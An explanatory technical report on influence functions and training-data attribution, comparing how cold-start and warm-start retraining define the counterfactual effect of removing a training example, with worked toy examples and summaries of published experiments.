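# Cold-start and warm-start retraining: which counterfactual influence estimates answer

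## What an influence estimate is meant to tell us

Training-data attribution traces what a model does back to the examples it learned from. An attribution method gives each training example a score for its effect on some chosen behaviour of the model. People use the scores to find mislabelled data, debug bad predictions, choose training data and, more recently, decide how much to pay data owners. Most of these scores are based on a counterfactual, the model that would exist if the training data had been different. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s for much smaller models, estimate that model's behaviour without training it.

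Koh and Liang (2017) applied the technique to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. In one test, they trained a classifier on 55,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, then picked a test image that it misclassified. The technique is meant to identify which training images caused an error like this.

### From a misread digit to a number

The classifier is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. There were 7,840 of them in this case, and $\theta$ stands for the whole list. For a single example $z$ (an image together with its correct label), the loss $L(z,\theta)$ is a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. The training loss is the average over all $N$ training examples,

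$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta),$$

and training is a search for parameters that make this average small. Write $\hat\theta$ for the parameters that the search returns.

The gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss on $z$ changes as that parameter increases. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at $\hat\theta$, and it describes the curvature of that loss. The higher the curvature in a direction, the faster the training loss rises as the parameters move that way from $\hat\theta$, so they can move further in low-curvature directions before the loss rises much.

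One also has to choose a measured output, the number whose change the scores are meant to explain. For the misread digit, the obvious choice is the loss on the test image, $L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)$, but researchers also use the logit (the raw score for a class before the model turns scores into probabilities) or a margin (the lead of the correct class over its rivals). Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, held everything else fixed and compared exact effects on several outputs of one classifier. One version of the margin ranked the training examples exactly as the loss did, because each is a steadily rising or falling function of the other. The logit and a second version of the margin gave clearly different rankings.

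With an output chosen, the leave-one-out effect of a training example $z_k$ is easy to write down. Delete the example, train again by some stated procedure, call the result $\hat\theta_{-k}$, and subtract:

$$\Delta_k = L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-k})-L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta).$$

This report uses the sign convention in this formula throughout. A positive $\Delta_k$ means that removing the example raises the test loss, so the example was helping, while a negative $\Delta_k$ means that removing it lowers the loss, so the example was doing harm. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of the field, uses the same convention and gives the usual names for helpful and harmful examples, proponents and opponents. The training images most responsible for a misread digit are its strongest opponents, those with the most negative $\Delta_k$.

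This definition is easy to understand and applies to any model that can be trained, but scoring every example takes $N+1$ training runs, or 55,001 for the digit classifier. That count also assumes that training on the same data always returns the same model. Neural networks start from random parameters and see their data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models, and deleting one example can easily have a smaller effect than changing the random seed. Averaging over many runs reduces this noise, but Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that halving the error in a single leave-one-out effect takes about four times as many models.

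*LoRIF* (2026), a paper on large-scale attribution, shows how many training runs even a deliberately small experiment can require. The experiment used 1,024 text sequences to train GPT2-small, a small language model by present standards. Measuring the effect of removing each of 50 sequences individually, averaged over 50 seeds, took 2,550 training runs. Doing the same for all 1,024 sequences would have taken 51,250.

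### The influence-function formula

Influence functions replace all those runs with a calculation at the trained parameters. The approximate change in the parameters when $z_k$ leaves the training set is

$$\hat\theta_{-k}-\hat\theta\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_k,\hat\theta).$$

The estimated change in the parameters is the gradient of the removed example's loss, multiplied by the inverse of the Hessian and divided by the number of training examples. During training, the example moved the parameters towards values that lowered its own loss, so removing it moves them slightly back towards values where that loss is higher.

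To get from parameters to the misread digit, take the inner product of this change with the gradient of the test loss (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up):

$$\Delta_k\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_k,\hat\theta).$$

The formula can be checked by hand on a toy case. Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, the training set is 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss is half the squared distance, $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$. Training returns the mean, which is 3. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the example 6 is $3-6=-3$, so the predicted change in $\theta$ from deleting the 6 is $-3/4$. The actual change is $-1$, because the mean moves to 2. For a test value of 4, the gradient of the loss is $-1$, so the predicted change in test loss is $+0.75$. The true change is from 0.5 to 2, or $+1.5$. The estimate has the right sign, since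 the 6 does help predict a 4, but it is half the true size. It falls short because the formula treats removing a quarter of the data as an infinitesimal change. With 55,000 numbers, the predicted shift in the mean would be off by one part in 55,000.

The Hessian had no effect in that example, but it matters a good deal in real models. Koh and Liang show this with a classifier that separates 1s from 7s. When they computed scores for a test image of a 7 without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 came out as helpful and every image of a 1 as harmful. This is roughly what someone would guess from the pictures, but it was wrong. With the Hessian included, many of the harmful images were 7s, drawn so differently from the test image that they made the model less likely to classify it as a 7. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the resistance from the other training examples.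 For the same gradient, removing an example hardly moves the parameters where the rest of the data constrains them tightly, but shifts them a lot where it does not.

This formula appears with different signs and scales in different papers. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of giving an example slightly more weight, so their version has a minus sign, and they multiply by $-1/N$ to get the effect of removal. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula for removing an example and leave out the $1/N$, which is the same for every example and so cannot affect a ranking. They also discuss language models, where researchers approximate the inverse of the full Hessian because nobody can compute it. The crudest of the three approximations the paper tests replaces the inverse with the identity matrix, which amounts to leaving the Hessian out, as in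 the experiment with the 7s.

The formula has a clear justification when the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature in every direction stays above some fixed positive number. Such a loss has exactly one minimum, and any training run that converges ends there, whatever its starting point. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters is the standard example, and Li and colleagues chose it for their controlled experiments because of this property. There is no such guarantee for neural networks, and practitioners seldom train them to a minimum. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a rival attribution method, reports that influence estimates agree well with retraining in simple convex models but often poorly in deep networks.

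### How to score an estimate

Judging how well influence estimates agree with retraining requires a numerical measure. Such a measure compares two lists, the estimated effects of some training examples and the effects that retraining produced. Four measures recur in the literature.

The Pearson correlation is the covariance of the estimates and the true effects divided by the product of their standard deviations. A value near 1 means that the estimates, plotted against the true effects, fall close to a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means that there is little or no linear relation. The correlation does not depend on scale, so an estimator that always returned a tenth of the true effect would score 1.

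The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. A value near 1 means the estimates put the examples in almost the right order, even if their sizes are badly distorted. If the correlation is near 0, we can learn almost nothing about an example's true rank from its estimated rank.

Kendall's tau also measures agreement in order, but it uses pairs of examples. It subtracts the number of pairs that the two lists put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then divides by the total number of pairs. A tau of 0.6 means that the lists agree on four pairs out of five. A tau of 0 means that they agree on half, as two unrelated orderings would on average. All three coefficients can range down to $-1$, for perfect disagreement.

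The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, differs from these in what it asks of an attribution method. Park and colleagues introduced it on the view that a good method ought to predict what happens when the training set changes, and that single deletions are not the only change worth predicting. The evaluator draws random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, trains a model on each, and records the measured output. The attribution method has to predict those outputs, and it does so by plain addition. Park and colleagues add up the scores of the examples that are in the subset. With the sign convention used here, in which a score is the effect of removal on the loss, each of those scores enters with a minus sign:

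$$\text{predicted loss}(S)=\text{constant}-\sum_{k\in S}\hat\Delta_k ,$$

where $\hat\Delta_k$ is the estimate of $\Delta_k$. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the subsets, averaged over test examples. A score near 1 means that the attributions correctly order the retrained models by their output on a given test example, and a score near 0 means that they are no use for this.

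Retraining setups vary between papers. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), for instance, used 100 random halves of the training set for most of its evaluations and trained a model from scratch on each.

Noise in the retrained models can lower the LDS even when the attributions are good. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how large this effect is. Let $\lambda$ be the variance in the output due to the random seed, divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. If the evaluator averages $R$ training runs per subset, the Pearson version of the score shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, and the usual Spearman version shrinks in much the same way. For a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, they estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43, so perfect attributions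 would score about 0.48 with one run per subset and about 0.77 with five. For the language model BERT on a question-answering dataset, $\lambda$ was only 0.19, and perfect attributions would score about 0.92 with one run per subset. With single runs, an LDS of 0.4 could therefore be close to the maximum for the CIFAR-10 classifier but mediocre for BERT.

### Trained again, but how?

All of these measures compare an estimate with the result of retraining, which the definition of $\Delta_k$ left to "some stated procedure". For neural networks, the choice of procedure matters, and researchers have retrained in different ways. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) notes that the classical definition of influence treats training as deterministic, a fixed rule that turns each dataset into one set of parameters. The procedure would hardly matter if that were true and the loss had a single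 minimum that every run reached.

Koh and Liang used a convolutional neural network as well as their simple digit classifier. To find the true effect of removing an image from the network's training set, they used a warm start, continuing from the trained parameters for another 30,000 steps without the image. The *LoRIF* experiment used cold starts, training each model again from its initial weights. Within each seed, the runs with and without the deleted example shared those weights, the data order and the division into batches. Sindlinger and colleagues removed whole categories of sentences at once. They gave both models the same initial weights but shuffled the data independently for each. The LDS requires the average output over many seeds after a large share of the data is removed.

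These are different experiments, though each could be described as "training the model again without the example", and for a neural network there is no reason to expect them to give the same answer. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) calls separating the quantity one wants from the method of approximating it a major lesson of recent work. Li and colleagues show why with their logistic regression, which has only one minimum and no randomness that could explain a disagreement. They scored training examples by the effect of a single gradient step from the trained parameters, and again by the inverse-Hessian response, which describes what happens when the model settles fully into its slightly shifted minimum. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated. The scores measured different quantities, so an estimator that reproduced one of them perfectly would have looked worthless when checked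 against the other.

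## Retraining from scratch without the example

Cold-start retraining discards the trained model and trains again from the original starting point without the example. For the digit classifier, this means a full training run on the other 54,999 images. Let $A(D,s)$ be the parameters that the training procedure returns for dataset $D$ and seed $s$. The seed represents everything random about a run, including the initial parameters, the order of the data and its division into batches. All other choices, such as the architecture and the number of passes over the data, are part of $A$ and stay fixed. Let $f(D,s)$ be the measured output of the resulting model, such as its loss on the misread digit.

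Removing $z_k$ and retraining gives $f(D_{-k},s')$, which we compare with $f(D,s)$. The comparison remains ambiguous until we say how $s'$ relates to $s$.

### One model or the average model

One option is to average over seeds on both sides:

$$\bar\Delta_k=\mathbb{E}_s\big[f(D_{-k},s)\big]-\mathbb{E}_s\big[f(D,s)\big].$$

The seed-averaged cold start describes the training algorithm. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this kind of quantity expected influence. They give data poisoning as a natural use for it, since an attacker who plants harmful training examples cannot know which initial parameters or batch order the victim will use.

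The other option is to keep the seed $s_0$ of the run that produced the model we have:

$$\Delta_k(s_0)=f(D_{-k},s_0)-f(D,s_0).$$

The same-seed cold start gives the difference between this particular classifier and the one that the same run would have produced without the image.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, describe the same-seed version step by step, crediting the definition to work by Hara and others in 2019. In plain stochastic gradient descent, each step moves the parameters against the summed gradients of one batch. Suppose $z_k$ is in the batch at step $t$. The counterfactual run matches the original until then, leaves out the gradient of $z_k$ at step $t$, and continues with the same later batches. The deletion directly removes only one gradient, but every later gradient is computed at slightly different parameters,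 so the difference between the two runs can grow.

Under this definition, two identical copies of an image can have different effects if the run used them at different steps. The influence-function formula gives them the same score because it depends only on the final parameters. The definition also applies to a single use of an example. Large language models often train on each sequence once, so removing that use removes the example. If a classifier makes ten passes over its data, removing an image altogether means taking it out of all ten.

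### The error that no attribution method can remove

The choice of seed limits how accurate an attribution method can be, as Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show with a standard decomposition. Suppose that a method predicts the number $\hat f$ for the output of a model retrained without $z_k$. Let $\bar f$ be the true average of that output over seeds. The expected squared error of the prediction is

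$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(\hat f-f(D_{-k},s))^2\big]=(\hat f-\bar f)^2+\mathbb{E}_s\big[(f(D_{-k},s)-\bar f)^2\big].$$

This follows from splitting the error into $(\hat f-\bar f)$ and $(\bar f-f)$ and squaring the sum. The cross term averages to zero because $\bar f$ is by definition the average of $f$. Ilyas and Engstrom call the first term on the right the reducible error, and a method that predicts $\bar f$ exactly brings it to zero. The other term, the irreducible error, is the variance across training runs. It does not contain $\hat f$, so improving the method cannot lower it.

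The error due to the seed is irreducible only for a method that is not given the seed, since the dataset cannot explain why two seeds give different models. If we fix all the randomness, retraining without $z_k$ always produces the same model, so the output has zero variance. Any remaining error comes from the attribution method.

Ilyas and Engstrom call this setting single-model attribution, because the method must predict how one specific model would respond to a change in its data. Their estimator, also named MAGIC, does this by differentiating through the whole training run. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, including Ilyas, use the same setting in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), where they fix every source of randomness for an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model.

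The prediction can be hard even when there is no irreducible error. A training run can respond so erratically to a small change in the data that the only way to learn the result is to run it. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore consider only smooth training procedures, which roughly means that doubling a small change in an example's weight doubles the change in the output. Many standard training routines are not smooth, and for those, they say, essentially no known attribution method can work well. One can often find a smooth variant of a routine, though this can take some effort, and the counterfactual then describes training with the variant rather than the original routine.

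### How many runs one effect takes

Variance between seeds can hide the effect that a leave-one-out measurement is meant to detect. Suppose that removing an image raises the loss on the misread digit by 0.01 on average, and that the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs that differ only in their seed. We train one model with the image and one without it, using independent seeds, and subtract their losses. The variance of the difference is $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.02$, so its standard deviation is about 0.14, fourteen times the average effect. If the noise is normally distributed, a single pair of runs gives the correct sign only about 53% of the time.

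Averaging over $n$ pairs brings the standard error down to $\sqrt{0.02/n}$. To reach 0.005, half the size of the effect, we need

$$n=\frac{0.02}{0.005^2}=800$$

pairs, or 1,600 training runs. The 800 runs on the full dataset can serve for every image, but each image still needs 800 runs of its own, which comes to 44 million for the 55,000 digits.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise in real networks. They used tiny datasets so that they could test every pair of training and test images. One training set had 150 handwritten digits from three classes, and the other had 500 colour photographs from CIFAR-10. They trained a small convolutional network ten times with each example and ten times without it, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run, giving 50 models with the example and 50 without.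 For each pair, they computed a p-value, the probability of seeing a mean effect at least as large as the one observed if the true mean effect were zero.

| What varied between runs | Mean p-value, digits | Mean p-value, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial parameters | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Batch order only | 0.025 | 0.487 |

On the digits, most of the noise came from the initial parameters, and most effects were clear once these were the same in every run. On the photographs, shuffling the batches was enough to hide a typical effect. More complex models were also noisier. With only the batch order varying, the mean p-value on the digits rose from 0.025 to 0.370 when the researchers added a third layer, and to 0.786 for a vision transformer fine-tuned through small added layers. In most of the experiments, some pairs of images had a stable effect, but they were rare, and Nguyen and colleagues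 recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs.

These p-values are a rough guide at best. The test assumes independent samples, but the five checkpoints from one run resemble each other. A well-calibrated test should also give an average p-value of about 0.5 on pure noise, but the averages here are 0.692 and 0.786. The tiny datasets matter too, because one image out of 150 is a much larger share of the data than one out of 55,000. The effect of a single image tends to shrink as the dataset grows, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the variation across runs rose at first with more data, then fell as the effects became small.

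They also compared the average effects with the average estimates from influence functions and other gradient-based methods. In the digit experiment with varying initial parameters, they found no correlation and concluded that none of the methods captured the true effects. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* offers another explanation, which is that the target was too noisy to tell whether the estimates were right. Its experiment used a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out outputs was close to zero for individual runs. But the correlation between their means approached 0.9 as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds, even though the runs with and without the example did not share seeds.

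With ten runs on each side, Nguyen and colleagues may not have had enough data to tell a bad estimator from a noisy target. The methods they tested might still have failed with more runs. The concrete experiment used unrolled differentiation, which follows the actual training run, and tested it on a small network with tabular data, an easier case than an image classifier.

Removing an example can change how much the models' predictions vary without changing their mean, so even a perfectly measured average can miss part of the example's influence. In a one-dimensional regression from the same paper, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from seed to seed. The paper also ranked random subsets of the training data, once by their effect on the mean and once by their effect on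 the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 8% of their members for the concrete data and 11% for MNIST, about the overlap expected by chance.

### What has to stay the same

For a fine-tuned language model, retraining "from scratch" usually means starting again from the pretrained weights, without repeating the pretraining. Ilyas and Engstrom did this with GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on examples of instructions and responses. This is a cold start for the fine-tuning stage, but the counterfactual model has still seen all the pretraining data. If that data contained a near-copy of the deleted example, the model may behave almost as before, and a leave-one-out effect near zero would not mean that the model didn't need the information.

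Researchers can also choose the starting point for convenience. Ilyas and Engstrom report that they can make an erratic training procedure smooth by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the initial model. They acknowledge that the scores then leave out the effect of any data used in those first steps.

Deleting an example also changes the rest of the run. With 1,025 sequences in batches of eight, one pass takes 129 steps, the last on a single sequence. With any one sequence deleted, a pass takes 128. Worse, shuffling the shorter list will generally produce a quite different order, even with the same seed. A comparison that looks like a same-seed cold start would then include all the noise of a new batch order, which was enough to hide most effects for the CIFAR-10 photographs. A seed-averaged cold start is less sensitive to the reordering because it averages over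 batch orders, but the difference of one step per pass remains.

The usual remedy is to leave the example in place and set its weight in the loss to zero, as Nguyen and colleagues did, and also Ilyas and Engstrom. The batches, their order and the number of steps stay the same, and only the deleted example's gradient disappears. If the program averages the gradients in a batch instead of adding them up, dividing by the original batch size leaves the other examples' weights unchanged, while dividing by the number of remaining examples slightly increases them. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using averages over the batch, causes a further problem because an example with zero weight still contributes to those averages and so affects the other examples in its batch.

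Holding the later batches fixed is harder to justify when a system's behaviour determines what data it receives next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* deals with this case. Removing one occurrence of an example can change the data that follows, so replaying the recorded data can give the wrong counterfactual.

### Is a single seed arbitrary?

One might object that the same-seed cold start depends on an arbitrary seed, $s_0$. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that an example's influence can change significantly with the seed, so why should we care what would have happened under this one?

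If we want to know about the model in front of us, the seed is part of how that model came about, just as the dataset is. Answering the question for individual seeds also answers it for the average. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\Delta_k(s)\big]=\bar\Delta_k,$$

and anyone who could predict same-seed effects perfectly could recover the seed-averaged effect by repeating the prediction for many seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom make this point and add that it does not work in reverse. Suppose that removing an example raised the test loss by 0.2 under half of all seeds and lowered it by 0.2 under the other half. The average effect would be zero, though the example made a large difference to every single model.

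Using the same seeds with and without the example can also reduce the number of training runs needed. If the paired outputs have a correlation of $\rho$ across seeds, the variance of their difference falls from $2\sigma^2$ to $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. With $\rho=0.9$, the invented case would need 80 pairs instead of 800.

The objection is stronger when training is erratic. If any small disturbance leads to a quite different model, $\rho$ is close to zero, and the same-seed model is effectively another random draw. Its difference from the original is a fact about that run, but deleting an irrelevant example might have changed the output just as much, so we learn little about the example from it. Whether a single seed gives a useful answer therefore depends on how smoothly the training procedure responds to changes in its data, which has to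 be checked for each procedure.

Nguyen and colleagues mention a compromise, which is to hold fixed the trained model we already have and vary only the seed of the retrained one. This mixes the effect of the example with the luck of the original run. Suppose our model's test loss happens to be 0.1 below the average for its training algorithm. Retrained models will mostly be closer to that average whichever image we remove, so every image will seem to have lowered the test loss by about 0.1, ten times the true effect in the invented example.

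## Retraining from the trained model, and why the result can differ

Warm-start retraining begins with the model we already have. For the digit classifier, we take the 7,840 trained parameters $\hat\theta$, drop one image, and carry on training with the other 54,999 until the loss stops falling. Call the result $\theta^{\text{warm}}_{-k}$, and write $g(\theta)$ for the measured output of a model with parameters $\theta$. The effect of the image is then

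$$\Delta^{\text{warm}}_k=g(\theta^{\text{warm}}_{-k})-g(\hat\theta).$$

Retraining from the trained model does not require the original initial weights, the seed or the training code, which matters to anyone who has downloaded someone else's model. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, consider someone who has the final parameters and the training data but cannot rerun the training. That person can measure how sensitive the finished model is to an example, but not how much the example contributed to the model.

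Cold-start and warm-start retraining can give very different results, even for a model with two weights and two training examples. The model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ for an input $(x_1,x_2)$, and its loss is half the squared error. Example A has input $(1,0)$ and target 1, and example B has input $(1,1)$ and target 2. Fitting A requires $w_1=1$ and fitting B requires $w_1+w_2=2$, so training on both examples from $(0,0)$ ends at $(1,1)$.

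The prediction for the test input $(0,1)$ is $w_2$. If we delete B, a cold start from $(0,0)$ ends at $(1,0)$, because the error on A does not depend on the second weight and gradient descent leaves that weight at zero. A warm start from $(1,1)$ stays at $(1,1)$, because the model already fits A exactly and the gradient is zero.

| Retraining without B | Final weights | Prediction for (0,1) | Effect of deleting B |
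|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start from (0,0) | (1,0) | 0 | −1 |
| Warm start from (1,1) | (1,1) | 1 | 0 |

Both effects are correct. The model's second weight is non-zero only because of B, but training on A alone afterwards does not move it back toward zero.

The same thing happens whenever a model fits its training set exactly under squared error and the loss has no other terms. Every example then has a zero gradient, so the model is still at a minimum after we delete any one of them, and a warm start gives an effect of zero for every example. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, never reaches zero, so a classifier's parameters would keep changing, though often very slowly.

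### When the starting point matters

Cold and warm starts give the same result when both converge on a strongly convex loss, because it has only one minimum. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) call any difference between the two results the warm-start gap in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They point out that overparameterised networks, which have more parameters than training examples, have many optima, and that the details of training determine which one a run reaches.

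*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a short proof that, for linear models with squared error, gradient descent ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point, if it converges to an exact fit at all. The gradient for a single example is the input multiplied by a number, so each step adds some combination of the training inputs to the weights. The weights can therefore only reach points that differ from the starting point by such a combination. Only one exact fit is among those points, and it is the closest one to the start.

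With B deleted, the only training input is $(1,0)$, so the weights can only move horizontally. The exact fits form the vertical line $w_1=1$. A horizontal path from $(0,0)$ meets this line at $(1,0)$, while $(1,1)$ is already on it.

The proof also holds for gradients computed on random batches, and the step size doesn't change the result as long as training converges. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) derives the same rule for gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, as a special case of a more general theorem. But the rule is specific to gradient descent. Gunasekar and colleagues show that with some other optimisers, the step size or the momentum can also change which optimum training reaches.

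Whether the starting point has a lasting effect also depends on the loss function. Suppose a linear classifier can separate two classes perfectly, and we train it with the logistic loss and no penalty on its weights. Gunasekar and colleagues cite an earlier result that the weights grow without limit while the decision boundary approaches the one with the widest margin. There is only one such boundary, so cold and warm starts would eventually classify inputs the same way, even if the model has more parameters than examples.

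### Warm starts in neural networks

No rule this simple tells us where a neural network will end up, but experiments show that its starting point can still matter after long training. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, were interested in companies that receive new data every day and would like to update yesterday's model instead of starting again. They trained image classifiers to convergence on half of a dataset, then continued on all of it. For comparison, they trained other classifiers on the full dataset from random weights. These are the accuracies on held-out images for the runs that used the Adam optimiser:

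| Model | CIFAR-10, cold / warm | CIFAR-100, cold / warm | SVHN, cold / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.0% / 74.4% | 41.4% / 35.0% | 93.6% / 93.5% |
| Three-layer network | 39.4% / 36.1% | 11.6% / 9.9% | 76.7% / 69.4% |
| Logistic regression | 33.8% / 33.3% | 10.2% / 9.9% | 22.4% / 22.2% |

The warm start made little difference to logistic regression, which has a convex loss. It usually made the neural networks worse, although it hardly affected the ResNet on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The cold- and warm-started networks fitted their training data about equally well but found different solutions, and the warm-started ones generalised less well. Poor optimisation therefore does not explain the gap. A few epochs (passes over the data) on the first half of CIFAR-10 were enough to cause some damage.

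Ash and Adams then tried many combinations of batch size and learning rate. Some warm-started ResNets matched the cold-started ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights. This is a problem for measuring influence with a warm start, because a run with a high enough learning rate may lose most of its connection to the trained model and give a result closer to a cold start with a new seed.

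The remedy in "On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training" is to multiply the old weights by a number between 0 and 1 and add a little random noise before continuing training. A multiplier of 1 with no noise is an ordinary warm start. Small multipliers come close to a fresh initialisation, so intermediate values give a range of retraining experiments between warm and cold starts.

Later researchers have treated the warm-start problem as a form of plasticity loss, in which earlier training makes a network less able to learn from new data. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) distinguishes networks that can no longer fit the new training data from those that fit it but generalise badly, as Ash and Adams's networks did. *FIRE* (2026) lists several possible warning signs of plasticity loss, including inactive neurons and very large weights.

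Some common methods for improving generalisation do little to close the gap. In an experiment in *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025), dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points after a warm start and 10.1 after a cold one. Penalties on large weights have given mixed results. Ash and Adams found that they helped but left a gap. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) reports that they generally closed the gap in small models but brought no advantage in VGG-16, a larger convolutional network.

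Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) had more success by adjusting the learning rate in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* They trained convolutional networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the full dataset for another 70. Large weights make a given update less effective, so the researchers kept the size of the weights fixed and raised the learning rate again for the second phase. The networks reached the same final accuracy regardless of how much of the data they were first trained on.

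All these studies add data to a model trained on part of a dataset, whereas a leave-one-out experiment removes one example from a model trained on all of it. Ash and Adams found that the accuracy gap shrank as the first share of the data grew, so a warm start without one image may well be as accurate as a cold start. But two equally accurate models can still differ in their predictions for a particular test image, and that difference may be much larger than the effect of one training example.

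### How long to keep training

Weight penalties could not reliably close the gap in large networks, but adding one to the two-point example does make cold and warm starts agree, provided that we train for long enough. Suppose we add 0.005 times the squared norm of the weights to the average loss:

$$J(w)=\tfrac12\Big[\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2+\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-2)^2\Big]+0.005\,(w_1^2+w_2^2).$$

This loss has a single minimum, at about $(1.000,\,0.981)$. We delete B by setting its weight in the loss to zero, so the average still divides by two. The remaining loss also has a single minimum, where

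$$0.5\,(w_1-1)+0.01\,w_1=0 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.01\,w_2=0,$$

which gives weights of about $(0.980,\,0)$. (Dividing by one instead would change the first weight to 0.990 but leave the second at zero.) Cold and warm starts both converge to this point, and the effect of deleting B on our test prediction is about −0.981 in either case.

A cold start gets there quickly because its second weight starts at zero. In a warm start, only the penalty acts on that weight, and at a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies it by $1-0.1\times0.01=0.999$.

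| Warm-start steps | Second weight | Measured effect of deleting B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.971 | −0.010 |
| 100 | 0.887 | −0.093 |
| 1,000 | 0.361 | −0.620 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | −0.974 |
| No limit | 0 | −0.981 |

After 100 steps, the first weight is within about 0.0001 of its final value, and each further step lowers the loss by less than 0.00001. Someone watching the loss might reasonably decide that training had finished, but the measured effect would still be less than a tenth of its final size.

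The counterfactual question must therefore specify how long retraining lasts. Li and colleagues define influence to include the training process that produces the counterfactual model. Stopping early can also have much the same effect as penalising movement away from the trained weights, as Bae and colleagues note for quadratic losses. In our example, retraining for 100 steps leaves the second weight where it would converge if we added a penalty of 0.0475 times the squared distance from the trained weights.

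### Further training

Wei and colleagues propose a version of warm-start retraining for a limited number of steps, which they call further training. They continue from $\hat\theta$ with the example and again without it, subtract one output from the other, and average the difference over random seeds. Let $F_T(D,\xi)$ be the parameters after $T$ more steps on dataset $D$, where $\xi$ stands for the random order of the data. The effect of example $z_k$ is

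$$\Delta^{\text{FT}}_k=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[g(F_T(D_{-k},\xi))-g(F_T(D,\xi))\big].$$

The subtraction is needed because people often stop training a network before it reaches a minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting. If we continue training without one example, the network also gets better at fitting all the others, and this can easily change it more than the deletion does. Bae and colleagues use a partly trained classifier to illustrate the problem. Influence functions predict a change near the deleted point, but retraining shifts the whole decision boundary as the model fits the rest of the data. Bae and colleagues regard the effect of longer training as a nuisance.

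The same problem occurs in the original two-point example, without the penalty. We train from $(0,0)$ on both examples at a learning rate of 0.1 but stop after 20 steps, when the weights are about $(1.045,\,0.768)$. This time, we delete A by giving it zero weight and continue for another 20 steps. The second weight rises to 0.850, so deleting A seems to have raised our test prediction by 0.082. But if we keep both examples for those 20 steps, the weight rises to 0.870. The effect of deleting A is therefore about −0.019, while the uncorrected estimate of 0.082 is four times as large and has the wrong sign.

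Further training on the complete dataset doesn't change a fully converged model, so the subtraction gives the same result as comparing with the original model.

The other correction, averaging over seeds, reduces the noise from batch order in the new training steps. It does not average over the original training run. Both runs in each pair start from the same trained model and share any chance effects of its original training, so the result still describes that particular model. Bae and colleagues had already compared continued training with and without an example, and Wei and colleagues added the averaging over seeds.

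Wei and colleagues tested further training on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 images and SST-2, a dataset of short texts labeled positive or negative. They averaged over 100 seeds and used a tenth of the original learning rate in their main experiments, reasoning that the models were already closer to convergence. A small network that predicts the strength of concrete got up to 500 more epochs after its original 1,000, the CIFAR-10 network got up to 10 after 50, and the language model BERT got one after 19.

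Wei and colleagues also spread the deletion of an example over the whole epoch. Normally, an example appears in one batch per epoch and has a weight of $1/B$ in that batch's average loss, where $B$ is the batch size. They kept the example in its batch but subtracted $1/N$ times its loss from every batch's loss, where $N$ is the number of training examples. With about $N/B$ batches in an epoch, the subtractions add up to roughly $1/B$ and cancel the example's usual weight. They believe this also makes the result depend less on which batch contains the example.

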